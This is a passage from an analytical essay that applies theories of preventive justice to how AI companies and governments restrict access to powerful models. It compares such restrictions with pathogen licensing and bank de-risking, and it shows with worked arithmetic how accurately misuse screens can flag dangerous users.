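*Preventive Justice*, by the Oxford lawyers Ashworth and Zedner (2014), is the fullest attempt to supply the missing limits. It accepts that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, so it can't dismiss prevention as an abuse of power. It also describes a "duty of justice", which requires the state to respect individual rights and treat people as responsible for their own choices. The two duties conflict when officials want to act before they have much evidence. Ashworth and Zedner think that protection usually takes priority in practice.

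The book covers stop-and-search, police containment of crowds, detention before trial, crimes of preparation and possession, indefinite sentences for "dangerous" offenders, counterterrorism powers, quarantine and immigration detention. It also examines civil preventive orders, the best known being Britain's anti-social behaviour order, or ASBO. A court could use an ASBO to forbid someone from doing otherwise lawful things, such as entering a particular street. Breaking the order was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

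Ashworth and Zedner want several restraints on measures like these:

- Coercion should be a last resort. An authority has to justify restricting someone and show that milder means would not do.
- People start with a presumption of harmlessness. The authority must make the case against them, and they don't have to prove that they are safe.
- Courts should be cautious about claims of dangerousness, including those that come from expert witnesses or risk calculations.
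- A person facing a preventive order needs procedural safeguards, even if the law calls the order civil. The authors consider this no less pressing than safeguards in criminal law.
- The conditions of detention should match its purpose. The state is holding the person to protect others and not to punish him, so it should not treat him like a convict.
- Preventive powers should meet the standards of the rule of law, with clear rules that people can know in advance, and outsiders should be able to scrutinise how officials use them.

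The list rests on an analogy with punishment. The law limits punishment because punishment takes away liberty and may fall on the wrong person. Preventive measures can do both, so they need limits too. The analogy is persuasive for detention but weakens as the restriction gets lighter. For example, nobody thinks a town needs a hearing before it locks the park at night. Some safeguards are also hard to transfer, because a criminal court can ask whether the defendant committed a defined act on a particular day, but a court predicting conduct has no such act to examine.

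British judges partly solved this problem by requiring strict proof of past conduct but not of the prediction. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that proceedings for an anti-social behaviour order (ASBO) were civil, but that magistrates still had to be sure, to the criminal standard, that the person had already behaved anti-socially. Whether an order was necessary to prevent further anti-social behaviour remained a matter of judgment.

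Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive Justice*, admires Ashworth and Zedner's book but thinks it misses an implication of its own history. Ashworth and Zedner show that prevention was part of the liberal state from the beginning, including in its criminal law. They then treat the principles of punishment as sound and extend them to prevention to correct its faults. Carvalho replies that if liberal law was always preventive, its principles may be part of the problem. People also often demand security in the name of liberty, so the conflict between the duties to protect security and liberty lies within liberal thought.

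This history weakens any claim that preventive restrictions are foreign to an otherwise sound legal tradition, but it does less to weaken the case for limits on such restrictions. The age of a practice doesn't justify it, and a rule that an accuser must prove his case may be a good rule even if the courts that developed it also jailed vagrants on suspicion. Five years later, Ashworth and Zedner were still calling for principles to restrain what they described as the excesses of the preventive state, according to a summary by the campaign group Prevent Watch.

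### The presumption of harmlessness

The presumption of harmlessness on Ashworth and Zedner's list comes from Jean Floud and Warren Young, who argued in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981) that people have a right to be presumed harmless in the future, much as a defendant has a right to be presumed innocent of a past offence. The philosopher Antony Duff gives the moral reason for this presumption. A state should treat its citizens as responsible agents who can understand the law and choose to obey it, and it fails to do so when it confines someone because she will probably choose to break the law.

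*Preempting Oneself* (Katz, 2022) recounts an example from Robert Nozick. One country spins a roulette wheel that has a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour. Another country builds up its weapons, which has the same chance of ending in the same damage. Nozick thought that the neighbour would be justified in attacking to stop the wheel but not to stop the arming, so the size of the risk can't be all that matters. A natural explanation is that weapons do no harm until somebody decides to use them, and the country may decide not to.

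Restricting a person because she will probably break the law does not deny that she is free to obey it, since people predict one another's free choices all the time. Lenders, for example, expect some borrowers to default without regarding them as machines. The argument that such a restriction wrongs her by denying her freedom therefore fails. Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, likewise finds that human freedom alone does not show preventive detention to be wrong.

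The argument needs the moral premise that people are entitled to a certain trust until their own conduct gives others reason to withdraw it. Floud and Young's presumption supplies this premise. It is a rule about who bears the burden of proof, so a high statistical risk does not refute it, just as a high conviction rate does not refute the presumption of innocence.

The presumption also explains why some preventive measures trouble people less than others. Searching every passenger at a security check implies no judgment about any of them. People in quarantine may be dangerous, but nobody is predicting that they will choose to do wrong. The presumption matters most when an authority singles someone out because of what it thinks they will choose to do.

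Floud and Young argue that a person who has already done or attempted grave harm can no longer claim the presumption of harmlessness in full. A court may then ask how to divide the remaining risk fairly between him and the people he might hurt. This argument gives some support to a longer sentence for a violent offender who is likely to attack again, but none to detaining someone only because he resembles such offenders.

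Zedner argues in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* that acting early denies people "the chance to remain innocent". A man who buys a knife in a rage but then throws it in a river deserves credit for throwing it away, and he couldn't have done so from a cell. Losing that chance matters, but leaving him free put his intended victim at risk. Zedner also argues that authorities who talk about crime before it happens end up punishing people before it happens, but this objection applies only when the measure is a punishment. Yaffe distinguishes prevention from punishment in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*. Most people accept that one may hurt an attacker before he strikes, yet punishing someone in advance never seems right.

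The legal philosophers Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword set a very demanding standard of proof for overriding the presumption. They think the state should act only if the evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise commit a serious crime. The restriction must be no greater than necessary, and the person may demand the state's reasons and contest them. They would apply the same standard to restrictions on a whole class of people, because those are the most likely to affect harmless people.

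Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that the standard can apply to predictions. A sceptic might object that a jury that convicts the wrong man is mistaken about a fact, whereas once the state has stopped someone, there is no fact about what he would have done. Their answer is that courts never have direct access to the facts of a crime either. Judges work from evidence and revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, and they can do the same with a prediction.

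That defends the idea of a mistaken prediction, but it doesn't show that the standard of proof should be the same. Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that it should be because the wrong is the same: in both cases the state judges a person adversely and takes away the benefit of the presumption. Perhaps so, but a month's curfew is a much smaller injury than a life sentence, and a standard of proof must also take account of the people a mistaken release would endanger. Their standard, applied strictly, would rule out almost all preventive restriction of individuals, since hardly any evidence can establish beyond reasonable doubt what a free person will choose. They concede that algorithms may not yet be able to meet it, and would keep the principle even at some loss of usefulness.

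### Liability through steps already taken

In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, the American criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan (2011) argues that the law's two traditional methods for dealing with dangerous people leave a gap. The law can punish responsible people after they commit crimes, and it can confine the mentally ill, but it has no proper method for dealing with someone who is sane, responsible and planning an attack. Legislatures have tried to fill the gap by criminalising ever earlier preparation, but some of the people caught under these laws deserve little or no punishment.

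Her solution comes from the ethics of self-defence. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, contrasts two threats to someone's life. In the first, a man points a gun at her and announces that he will kill her. In the second, she is at the bottom of a well and an enemy pushes an innocent man down on top of her. He will crush her unless she destroys him with a ray gun as he falls. (Philosophers of self-defence are fond of this sort of thing.)

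If the woman shoots first, the gunman can't complain, even though he might have missed or changed his mind, because by threatening her he has made it permissible for her to act on her prediction. Ferzan calls this liability and understands it as a limited forfeiture of rights. The falling man has forfeited no rights, so if the woman may kill him at all, it is because nobody can fairly ask her to value his life above her own.

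Ferzan thinks a person can become liable to restriction by the state in the way the gunman does. The person must intend harm, or be willing to risk it without justification, and must have acted on that intention. A fact-finder would have to establish both, and that the person still plans to finish the crime. An agency could then supervise him in ways designed to prevent that particular crime. It would review his case at set times and end the supervision once he had shown that he no longer meant to commit the crime.

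These conditions are much stricter than those for Britain's control orders. Under a 2005 law, the home secretary could restrict a person on "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that he was involved in terrorism-related activity. An order could determine where he worked, whom he met and when he left home, and could require him to wear an electronic tag. The government replaced control orders after 2011 with measures that Ferzan considers largely the same. Her conditions would require someone other than the minister to make the finding, and would require proof of an intention and an act rather than reasonable suspicion.

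Ashworth worried that a government could get round the presumption of innocence simply by making such orders civil. Ferzan finds two claims in this worry. She rejects the first, that only a criminal trial may judge a person's guilt. American prosecutors, for example, may leave a securities fraud to the financial regulator's civil lawyers, and nobody thinks that improper. She is more sympathetic to the second, that a civil system should give people the same protections as a criminal court, and she tentatively accepts requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. She can demand this more easily than Beyleveld and Brownsword can, because in her system much of what the state has to prove has already happened.

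The analogy with the gunman works best when an attack is close. Early preparation is usually ambiguous. Farmers and bombers both buy fertiliser, and only someone who already knows the buyer's intention can tell whether the purchase is a step towards an attack. A system that restricts people for their intentions therefore gives the state a strong reason to watch them to find out what they are thinking. Ferzan requires an act partly to keep the state from policing mere thoughts, but requiring an act does little to prevent this when the act can look innocent.

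Forfeiture itself is also disputed. In *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, Steinhoff (2015) argues that forfeiture alone can never make a defensive act permissible. In his view, a culpable attacker forfeits his rights even against unnecessary force, provided it is proportionate. If that is correct, forfeiture can explain why the gunman has no complaint, but not why the state should choose the mildest measure that will stop him. Ferzan's supervision could still be limited to what is necessary, but the limit would have to come from another principle, such as Ashworth and Zedner's last resort.

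Her theory mostly protects people who have taken no step towards a crime. The freelance security tester has not threatened anyone, so morally she is like the man falling down the well. So is anyone whose request falls within Anthropic's safety margin, where the company blocks requests it thinks are probably harmless. Restricting these people may still be permissible if the alternative is unfair to possible victims. But they still have grounds for complaint, and those who restrict them may owe them something in return. Ferzan reports a suggestion of this kind from the legal scholar Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg, who would accept pretrial detention if it isn't punitive, if innocent people could equally be subject to it, and if acquitted defendants receive compensation.

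### Prediction as a way to imprison fewer people

The American law professor Christopher Slobogin defends predicting who is dangerous, and he does so for humane reasons. In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) wants to reduce the US prison population, which is more than two million if jails are included. Voters and politicians won't release prisoners they believe to be dangerous, so somebody has to work out which prisoners are. Slobogin would rather use a statistical tool for this than a judge's instinct.

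In Slobogin's system, the law would set a minimum and maximum sentence according to what the offender deserves. The prison would have to release him after the minimum unless a risk assessment tool found him at high risk of committing a violent crime. In that case, a parole board of experts would decide how much longer he stayed, up to the maximum. Slobogin cites an audit of prisons in three states which estimated that about half the prisoners could go home if danger were the only reason for keeping them.

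About half of US states already use such tools in some way, but judges are free to ignore them. In Virginia, a 2016 study found that judges imprisoned 42% of the offenders for whom the tool had recommended an alternative to prison, but gave alternatives to only 23% of those for whom it hadn't. Without the tools, judges would still make predictions, and they may be more afraid of releasing the wrong person than of locking up the wrong person.

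In the earlier *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, Slobogin addresses the standard objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that prevention is punishment in disguise, that it violates the principle of legality, and that it dehumanises people. His sentencing proposal answers several of them. Under it, no prisoner serves more than he deserves, so even a prisoner whom the prediction tool misjudges cannot complain that his punishment was excessive. How often such tools misjudge people is a separate and difficult question.

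Slobogin's answer, however, depends on the offender's conviction, which limits what the state may do to him. Someone who has done nothing deserves no punishment, so the same reasoning would allow no restriction at all. Part of his case still applies to people who have never offended. If an authority is going to predict their behavior anyway, it should use a tested method that people can examine, and it should leave them free by default.

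### Forbidding an act and making it impossible

The restrictions discussed so far are mostly orders, which people can disobey. The state can also make disobedience impossible. After a man drove a car into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in March 2017, the authorities could threaten imitators with prison or put up concrete barriers that physically keep cars off the pavement. Beyleveld and Brownsword call the use of such barriers technological management, and their other examples include supermarket trolleys whose wheels lock at the edge of the car park.

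An AI company uses both methods. Its terms of use forbid attacks on other people's computers, and a user can break those terms and face a ban. A safety classifier that blocks a request for attack code works more like the barrier.

Beyleveld and Brownsword consider how restricting people in advance affects different kinds of people. Someone who obeys the law because it is right can no longer show that this is why they obey, and may in time forget that the question was a moral one. An opportunist loses only the chance to break the law, which is the purpose of the restriction, although the community also loses the chance to confront him about it. The person who thinks the rule is wrong suffers the most serious loss.

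A law that people can break leaves room for someone to break it in public and argue that it is unjust. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov gives the example of Rosa Parks, who could refuse to give up her seat on a segregated bus because the system was inefficient. The driver had to move the line between the sections as the bus filled up, which put her seat in the white section. A fully automated bus would have assigned her a different seat or kept her off altogether, so there would have been no refusal and no arrest.

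Parks's example does not show that people should be able to break every rule. She was right to disobey a vile rule, but nobody has a comparable claim to drive along a crowded pavement. Where the forbidden act is mass murder, preserving the chance to disobey on grounds of conscience has almost no value. The argument works only where reasonable people disagree about whether the rule protects anyone, or where the barrier also blocks things that people have every right to do. Beyleveld and Brownsword accept this. They think technological prevention should probably be a last resort where there is reasonable doubt about the measure, but not in general.

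They also want people to understand why their options have narrowed. The philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens behave well without noticing the laws or being able to say why their conduct is good. In Vallor's view, these people are not moral beings. They also have no way to object, which is perhaps the more practical worry. Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard would have put AI researchers in a similar position by steering them away from certain work without telling them. A visible block at least lets the tester know that somebody has made a decision about her request, though she still can't break the rule and make a court deal with her, as Parks did.

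## Is being refused an AI model the kind of restriction that needs justifying?

Ashworth and Zedner drew up their limits on prevention with cases like preventive detention in mind, where the state takes away a person's liberty because it considers him dangerous. A user whom OpenAI turns away from its security programme loses only the better version of a service she can still buy, and a company may owe no such protections to a customer it doesn't want.

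### Why a refusal might need no defence

Nobody is entitled to a company's product. A consultant can turn down a client without giving him a hearing, and a law requiring her to accept every client would itself restrict her freedom. A bank can usually do more damage by refusing someone than an AI company can, since it is hard to collect wages or pay rent without an account. Yet *De-risking*, guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the choice of customers as "ultimately a commercial one for the bank".

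Refused users also have alternatives. Anthropic's public model passes a blocked request to an older model, and rival companies sell their own. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that open models trail the strongest closed ones by only six to nine months, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). If he is right, many refusals only delay a user's access to a capability.

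Most countries require licences to drive, practise medicine or handle explosives. Requiring a driving licence doesn't imply that the applicant plans to cause a crash, and someone who fails the driving test has no grounds for complaint unless the examiner marked it wrongly.

### Why it might need one

Businesses have never been completely free to choose their customers. The common law required innkeepers and carriers to take anyone who could pay unless they had a good reason to refuse, partly because a traveller turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. Someone refused an AI model may be in a similar position, because few companies supply the strongest models and they tend to restrict the same things. For example, neither OpenAI's Red tier nor Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is open to freelance security testers.

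How much a substitute helps depends on the work. Last winter's model is fine for drafting emails, but the tester is paid for reporting a flaw before anyone else, so she could lose much of her income to competitors whose model is six months ahead of hers.

The claim that substitutes make a refusal harmless is also in some tension with the claim that the refusal protects the public. If an older model finds the same flaws, attackers can use it too. Both claims can be true for most users, because a substitute can be excellent at building websites and poor at breaking into them. They are hard to reconcile for a security tester, whose legitimate work involves the same task the refusal is meant to prevent.

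The appeal to commercial freedom also applies only if the company made the decision. Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 because of a government order, not because it wanted to turn customers away. A government that refuses people access through a company should have to justify the refusal as if it had refused them directly. Otherwise it could avoid limits on its power by getting a company to act for it.

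Refusing someone access to an AI model can need justifying, though usually much less than detaining them does. How much justification it needs depends on the kind of refusal, what the person loses, whether they can get similar help elsewhere, and whether a government is behind the decision.

### Licensing, listing and withholding

Under licensing, every applicant must show that she meets certain conditions before getting access, and failing to meet them doesn't mark her as dangerous. Whoever runs the scheme has to justify the conditions, which should relate to the danger and be ones that harmless people can meet with reasonable effort and expense. OpenAI's Blue tier is roughly a licence. Every applicant must have a hardware key and pass an identity check. The test of whether she would help the wider security ecosystem is vaguer and harder to defend.

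Listing means marking a named person as dangerous and denying her access that others get by default. The best-known example is the US no-fly list, which people have challenged in court. An AI company lists someone when it bans her account because it suspects she will misuse the model. The presumption of harmlessness applies directly to her, so the company needs evidence about her in particular and can't defend the ban by saying that the rule is the same for everyone.

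Withholding a capability means that the public doesn't get it at all. Nobody has judged the tester, so the developer instead has to justify its claims that the capability is dangerous enough to hold back and that the delay will achieve something. If it gives selected partners early access, it must also justify the selection. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do, which at least fits the programme's purpose in a way that choosing its largest customers would not.

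Companies and governments often mix withholding, licensing and listing. A classifier withholds an answer from anyone who sends a certain kind of request, but if the company counts a user's blocked requests and closes the account, it is listing that user. An applicant who gets OpenAI's ambiguous rejection message can't tell whether she has failed a licence condition or been listed.

A rule that restricts access by nationality is based on a prediction about a group, even though it looks like a licence condition. Anyone imposing it should therefore have evidence about the group and explain why checking individuals would not be enough.

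### Who may handle dangerous pathogens

US rules on dangerous pathogens combine licensing and listing. They cover "select agents and toxins", which are germs and poisons the government has listed because they could seriously threaten public health. A person counts as having access if she possesses one of them or can get hold of it, so the rules can apply to a cleaner with the key to a freezer where one is stored.

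A laboratory first has to register with the government. OpenJurist's *42 USC 262a* allows it to give access only to people it has determined to have a "legitimate need". The laboratory then asks for approval, and the applicant sends her form and fingerprints to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the group searches electronic records to see whether the law bars her. An office in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture decides whether to approve her.

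The government must refuse anyone who is a "restricted person". The category includes:

- people with a conviction, or a pending indictment, for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives, unlawful drug users and people in the country illegally
- people with a past commitment to a mental institution or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- nationals of countries that the US considers repeated supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
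- members and agents of terrorist organisations.

A second power comes close to listing. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* allows the government to refuse access to anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being a foreign agent. The government may also refuse or limit access where it finds this necessary to protect public health and safety.

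Approval lasts at most three years, and officials can cancel it earlier if they learn something new. A refused person has 180 days to appeal in writing and must state the facts she relies on. She can ask the FBI for a copy of her records. She remains restricted throughout the appeal.

These rules are cruder than the philosophers of preventive justice would like. A conviction for tax fraud is weak evidence of an interest in spreading plague. An indictment is only an accusation, and a person treated in a mental hospital decades ago has done nothing wrong. Still, the rules are easier to accept than a secret judgement of character, because most of the categories are public and concern facts that a person can check and dispute. They are also easier to accept because the harm could be enormous and a scientist who can't work with anthrax can still work with thousands of other microbes.

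AI companies can cite this system to defend licensing a narrow and very dangerous capability. It gives them much less support for restricting a general-purpose model, which people use for many purposes unrelated to the danger. Fable 5's original filter sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model to guard against a much narrower danger.

The pathogen system also divides the work. A laboratory judges need, the FBI checks records, and a health or agriculture office decides. For Daybreak, OpenAI uses an outside company to check identity but judges both the need and the risk itself.

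The tester would do no better under the pathogen rules. She has no laboratory to apply for her, and an applicant must be physically in the United States with a valid visa. Requiring an institution makes sense for pathogens that nobody should keep at home, but less sense in software security, where many skilled people work alone and need only a computer.

### How banks drop whole classes of customer

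Banks are supposed to apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules to each customer individually, but they sometimes drop everyone in a category, which regulators call de-risking. The US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking in 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the Treasury considers the practice inconsistent with the individual assessment expected of banks.

The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Debanked* (2024) explains why a bank might close an account even when it thinks the customer is probably honest. If an account earns the bank £100 a year and investigating its owner properly costs £500, the bank loses money by investigating, even if it is nearly certain that the customer is honest. If it keeps the account without investigating and the customer is a money launderer, it risks a fine that can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. Closing the account is the cheapest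 option. The same calculation applies to every similar customer, so the bank can drop them all without believing that most of them are criminals.

New Zealand's Kiwibank adopted such a policy in 2014, when it decided to drop all money transfer businesses whose business models didn't fit its appetite for risk, according to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *International perspectives on de-risking*. Migrants use these businesses to send wages home, so people who were never the bank's customers could also lose that service.

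British banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from 45,000 in 2016–17, according to Jamie Whyte's *Debanked*. *Debanked* attributes 170,000 of the 2021–22 closures to banks being unable to prove that the customers were not involved in financial crime. Closing accounts for that reason reverses the presumption that customers are harmless.

Whyte also counts 169 of these closures for every money-laundering conviction. Many launderers are never convicted, so the other 168 customers weren't necessarily innocent. Whyte's institute favours free markets and opposes the rules. Closures rose after new rules in 2017, but that doesn't prove the rules caused the rise. Even so, there are too many closures to dismiss as a few clerical mistakes.

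People disagree about how far governments are to blame. Thomson Reuters reported that the Treasury found profitability to be "the primary factor" in these decisions, with reputation and unclear regulatory expectations also contributing. Money Laundering News' *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticised this part of the Treasury's strategy. Profitability and regulation overlap as explanations, because the cost of complying with the rules is one reason these accounts are unprofitable.

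The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, describes more direct pressure from government examiners, who it says generally expect a bank to close a customer's account after filing several reports of suspicious activity about them. The institute has an interest in lighter regulation, but if it is right, officials largely make the decision to close such an account, even though the customer's letter comes from a private bank.

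De-risking can also work against its own purpose. The Treasury warned that it pushes money out of the regulated system, according to ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023). Banks can no longer watch that money for crime. An AI company that refuses many honest users may likewise send them to open-weight models, where nobody monitors requests. The company then loses the chance to notice the few dishonest users among those it refused.

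AI companies have similar incentives. An attack traced to a company's model could badly damage its reputation and lead to new regulation, while refusing a freelancer costs it one subscription. Large organisations also bring in more money, and vetting one of them is cheaper than vetting a thousand individuals. These incentives may help explain why OpenAI reserves Red for businesses, though it could also reasonably think that businesses keep dangerous tools more secure.

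AI companies should be less eager to de-risk than banks, because the 2024 proposal for cloud companies still hasn't been adopted and they don't face the legal penalties that banks do for missing a bad customer. If legislators introduce such penalties without also discouraging companies from refusing good customers, they should expect AI companies to behave like banks. The British regulator tries to limit de-risking by telling banks not to treat whole categories of customer alike and that they should rarely need to refuse anyone solely because of money-laundering rules. It also considers banks' de-risking strategies when it supervises them.

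### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to put the burden of justification on the government by law. Montana was the first. Its *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be "of the highest order" in protecting the public, and the government must be unable to achieve it by less restrictive means.

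This resembles the strict test that US courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights, and the act bases it on Montana's constitutional protections for property and free expression. The test doesn't require proven harm, so a state could try to show that a restriction was necessary to prevent an attack that had never happened, but it would need more than a plausible scenario. The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisance from data centres. The list omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, although it is explicitly incomplete.

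The act's definition of computing resources includes machine learning and online services, but the act binds only state and local government. A Montana resident whom OpenAI refuses therefore can't use it against the company, and it couldn't have stopped the federal order of June 2026. It might protect an AI company from a state that tried to make the company turn customers away.

Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, who campaign for these laws, want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing power, and object to making people ask for a "permission slip" to innovate. Their position is reasonable where the law can catch and punish offenders before they do much damage. It is much less convincing for capabilities that could help someone start an epidemic, and the pathogen rules already require permission in advance for that reason. Their complaint is also directed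 at governments, but a researcher who needs OpenAI's approval has to ask permission too. They could reply that a company has competitors and can't imprison anyone, but the point about competitors weakens as the number of suppliers falls.

Other states have done less:

- Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025. It stops cities, towns and counties from restricting the lawful use of computing power, including AI, in a home, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*.
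- A later Arizona bill would have let state agencies make rules specifically about AI only if the legislature had told them to address a specific harm and no less restrictive rule would work. The governor vetoed it on 19 June 2026 as redundant and likely to hinder responsible adoption of AI, as the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592* records.
- New Hampshire's House passed a bill close to Montana's in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026).
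- An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows, but the full House had not passed it by August.

Legislators also introduced bills in South Carolina and Virginia. Most of these proposals follow a model written by the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, according to the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*. The centre opposes them because they would make it very hard for local governments to restrict AI.

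### Does gating concentrate power?

Right-to-compute laws are meant to guard against the government. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argued more broadly in June 2026 that restricting access to models like Mythos concentrates power in a few companies and federal agencies. Companies decide who may use the strongest tools and which questions those tools will answer. The government can then use safety reviews and export controls to discipline companies it dislikes. The Stimson Center notes that the June order followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over military use of its models, which raised suspicions about the motive for the order but did not prove them.

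The think tank also doubts that restrictions improve safety much. If open models are only six to nine months behind, attackers will soon have something as good as Mythos whatever Anthropic does. It would rather put the time and money into repairing software faster and making systems harder to attack. It criticizes the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

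But a delay of six to nine months is worth having if defenders use it. Glasswing gave the makers of important software a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool, so restriction and resilience can support each other. The budget cut was a bad sign for resilience, but nothing suggests that Anthropic's restrictions caused it. The Stimson Center itself concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

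Anthropic would also keep much of its power if it ended the gating and sold Mythos to everyone, because it would still own the model, set its price and be able to change it. Open release would remove that control but, as Shevlane argued, would not give it to the public. But gating adds the power to choose who gets an advantage over whom. A software company in Glasswing can repair its products months before a rival outside it, and neither the rival nor its customers had any part in the decision.

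The argument about power is therefore stronger against long or self-interested restrictions than against restricting access in general. A developer gains little by withholding a hacking model for three months while others repair their software, but it gains a lot by stopping outsiders from using its model to build competing AI, even if it sincerely believes that restriction is safer. Fable 5's filter on AI development work is suspect for this reason, and someone other than Anthropic would have to determine whether the suspicion is justified.

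### Which limits carry over

Ashworth and Zedner's demand for clear rules that people can know in advance applies almost fully to AI companies. It imposes little burden, and the pathogen system meets much of it even though the stakes are higher. A company may withhold details that would help someone evade a filter, but it has no similar reason to hide who is eligible for a tier.

The presumption of harmlessness is a strong objection to listing but a much weaker one to licensing, since a provider can ask everyone for identification without suspecting anyone. Under licensing, it still means that a failed application should not count as evidence of danger. If the tester can't produce an employer's reference, OpenAI may refuse her Red access, but it shouldn't watch her ordinary account more closely for that reason.

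Ashworth and Zedner also want the conditions of detention to match its purpose, a principle that applies well to AI access. A restricted person may still enter a room where a laboratory keeps pathogens if staff lock the pathogens away and an approved colleague stays with her. Similarly, a user who is refused help writing exploits should still be able to use the model for other tasks. Anthropic's fallback comes fairly close to this, but closing the user's account for the same reason would not.

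The principle of last resort is weaker for a company than for a government. A company may choose a convenient filter over the mildest one as long as refused users lose little and can go elsewhere. Its duty to look for milder means grows as users lose more and have fewer alternatives. A government cannot appeal to commercial freedom, so it should have to show that milder means would fail, even when it restricts access through a company.

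Beyleveld and Brownsword's standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt mostly doesn't apply to AI refusals, because many of them only mean that the user spends a few minutes with a weaker model. The strongest case for a similar standard would be a long ban on a named person that all the main providers enforced together, because she would have no alternative.

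## How accurately can misuse be predicted, and who bears the mistakes?

Any standard for restricting people in advance depends on telling dangerous users from harmless ones. This is difficult with AI models because almost no users intend serious harm, so even a very accurate screen will mostly flag harmless people.

### Why an accurate screen flags mostly harmless people

Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 100 intend serious harm. The developer has a screen that catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

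| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend serious harm | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

The screen flags 100,098 people, and 99 of them are dangerous, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are dangerous, is about 0.1%. Someone who hears that the screen is "99% accurate" may assume that a flagged user is 99% likely to be dangerous. That confuses the chance that a dangerous user gets flagged with the chance that a flagged user is dangerous. The second depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who are dangerous.

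The screen is still informative. Before screening, any given user had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Screening raises that chance to about 1 in 1,000 for a flagged user and lowers it to 1 in 9.9 million for a cleared user. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at a user more closely, but it is not enough to conclude that the user is planning an attack.

Raising the catch rate hardly helps, because catching all 100 dangerous users would add only one correct flag. Reducing false flags helps much more. If the screen flagged 0.1% of harmless users instead of 1%, its positive predictive value would rise to about 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, the screen would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless users.

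The developer could also add a second screen. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's, about 98 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones would fail both, so about 9% of the people who failed both would be dangerous. But the mistakes are often related. If a professional security tester's request for attack code trips one filter, it will probably trip the next, because both react to the same words. A check that uses different evidence, such as her work history, would avoid more of these mistakes.

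Screening will also probably catch some attackers more often than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If so, the attackers who get past the screen are likely to be among the most capable.

### When refusing someone minimises the expected loss

A developer might reasonably refuse all the flagged users anyway, because letting in an attacker can cost far more than turning away an honest customer. Let p be the chance that a user will misuse the model, H the harm if she does, and B the benefit a harmless user loses if the developer refuses her. Allowing her access has an expected loss of p × H, and refusing her has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. The developer minimises expected loss by refusing when:

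p × H > (1 − p) × B

This is the same as refusing when H is more than (1 − p)/p times B. For the flagged users in the example, (1 − p)/p is 99,999 divided by 99, or about 1,010. If access is worth $100 to a typical user, refusal is justified once the harm from an attacker exceeds about $101,000. A single successful attack on a company can easily cost more than that, so the developer could turn away 99,999 harmless people to stop 99 attackers and still reduce the total loss.

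Refusal usually prevents only part of the harm and takes away only part of the benefit to harmless users, but the rule assumes that both are total. If refusal prevents a share e of the harm and takes away a share d of the benefit, the threshold becomes 1,010 × d/e. If half the attackers switch to an open-weight model that serves them just as well, the threshold doubles to about 2,020. If instead the developer sends blocked requests to an older model that preserves 90% of the benefit for harmless users and is no use to attackers, the threshold falls to about 101.

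Attackers refused by one AI model seem able to turn to another. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 398 requests for risky biological information to 52 models, and the most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. The study recorded whether each model answered, not how good the answer was, so refusals by a stricter but more capable model may still deny attackers something valuable.

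The rule's main weakness is that it sets no upper limit on H. Without a screen, the developer should refuse everyone once H exceeds about 100,000 times B. With one, it should refuse even the people the screen has cleared once H exceeds 9.9 million times B. If the harm is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, H is $10 trillion, or 100 billion times B. Under the rule, the developer should then refuse anyone whose chance of causing the pandemic is greater than one in 100 billion. The world has only about eight billion people, and no reference or clean record could bring the estimate for any of them that low.

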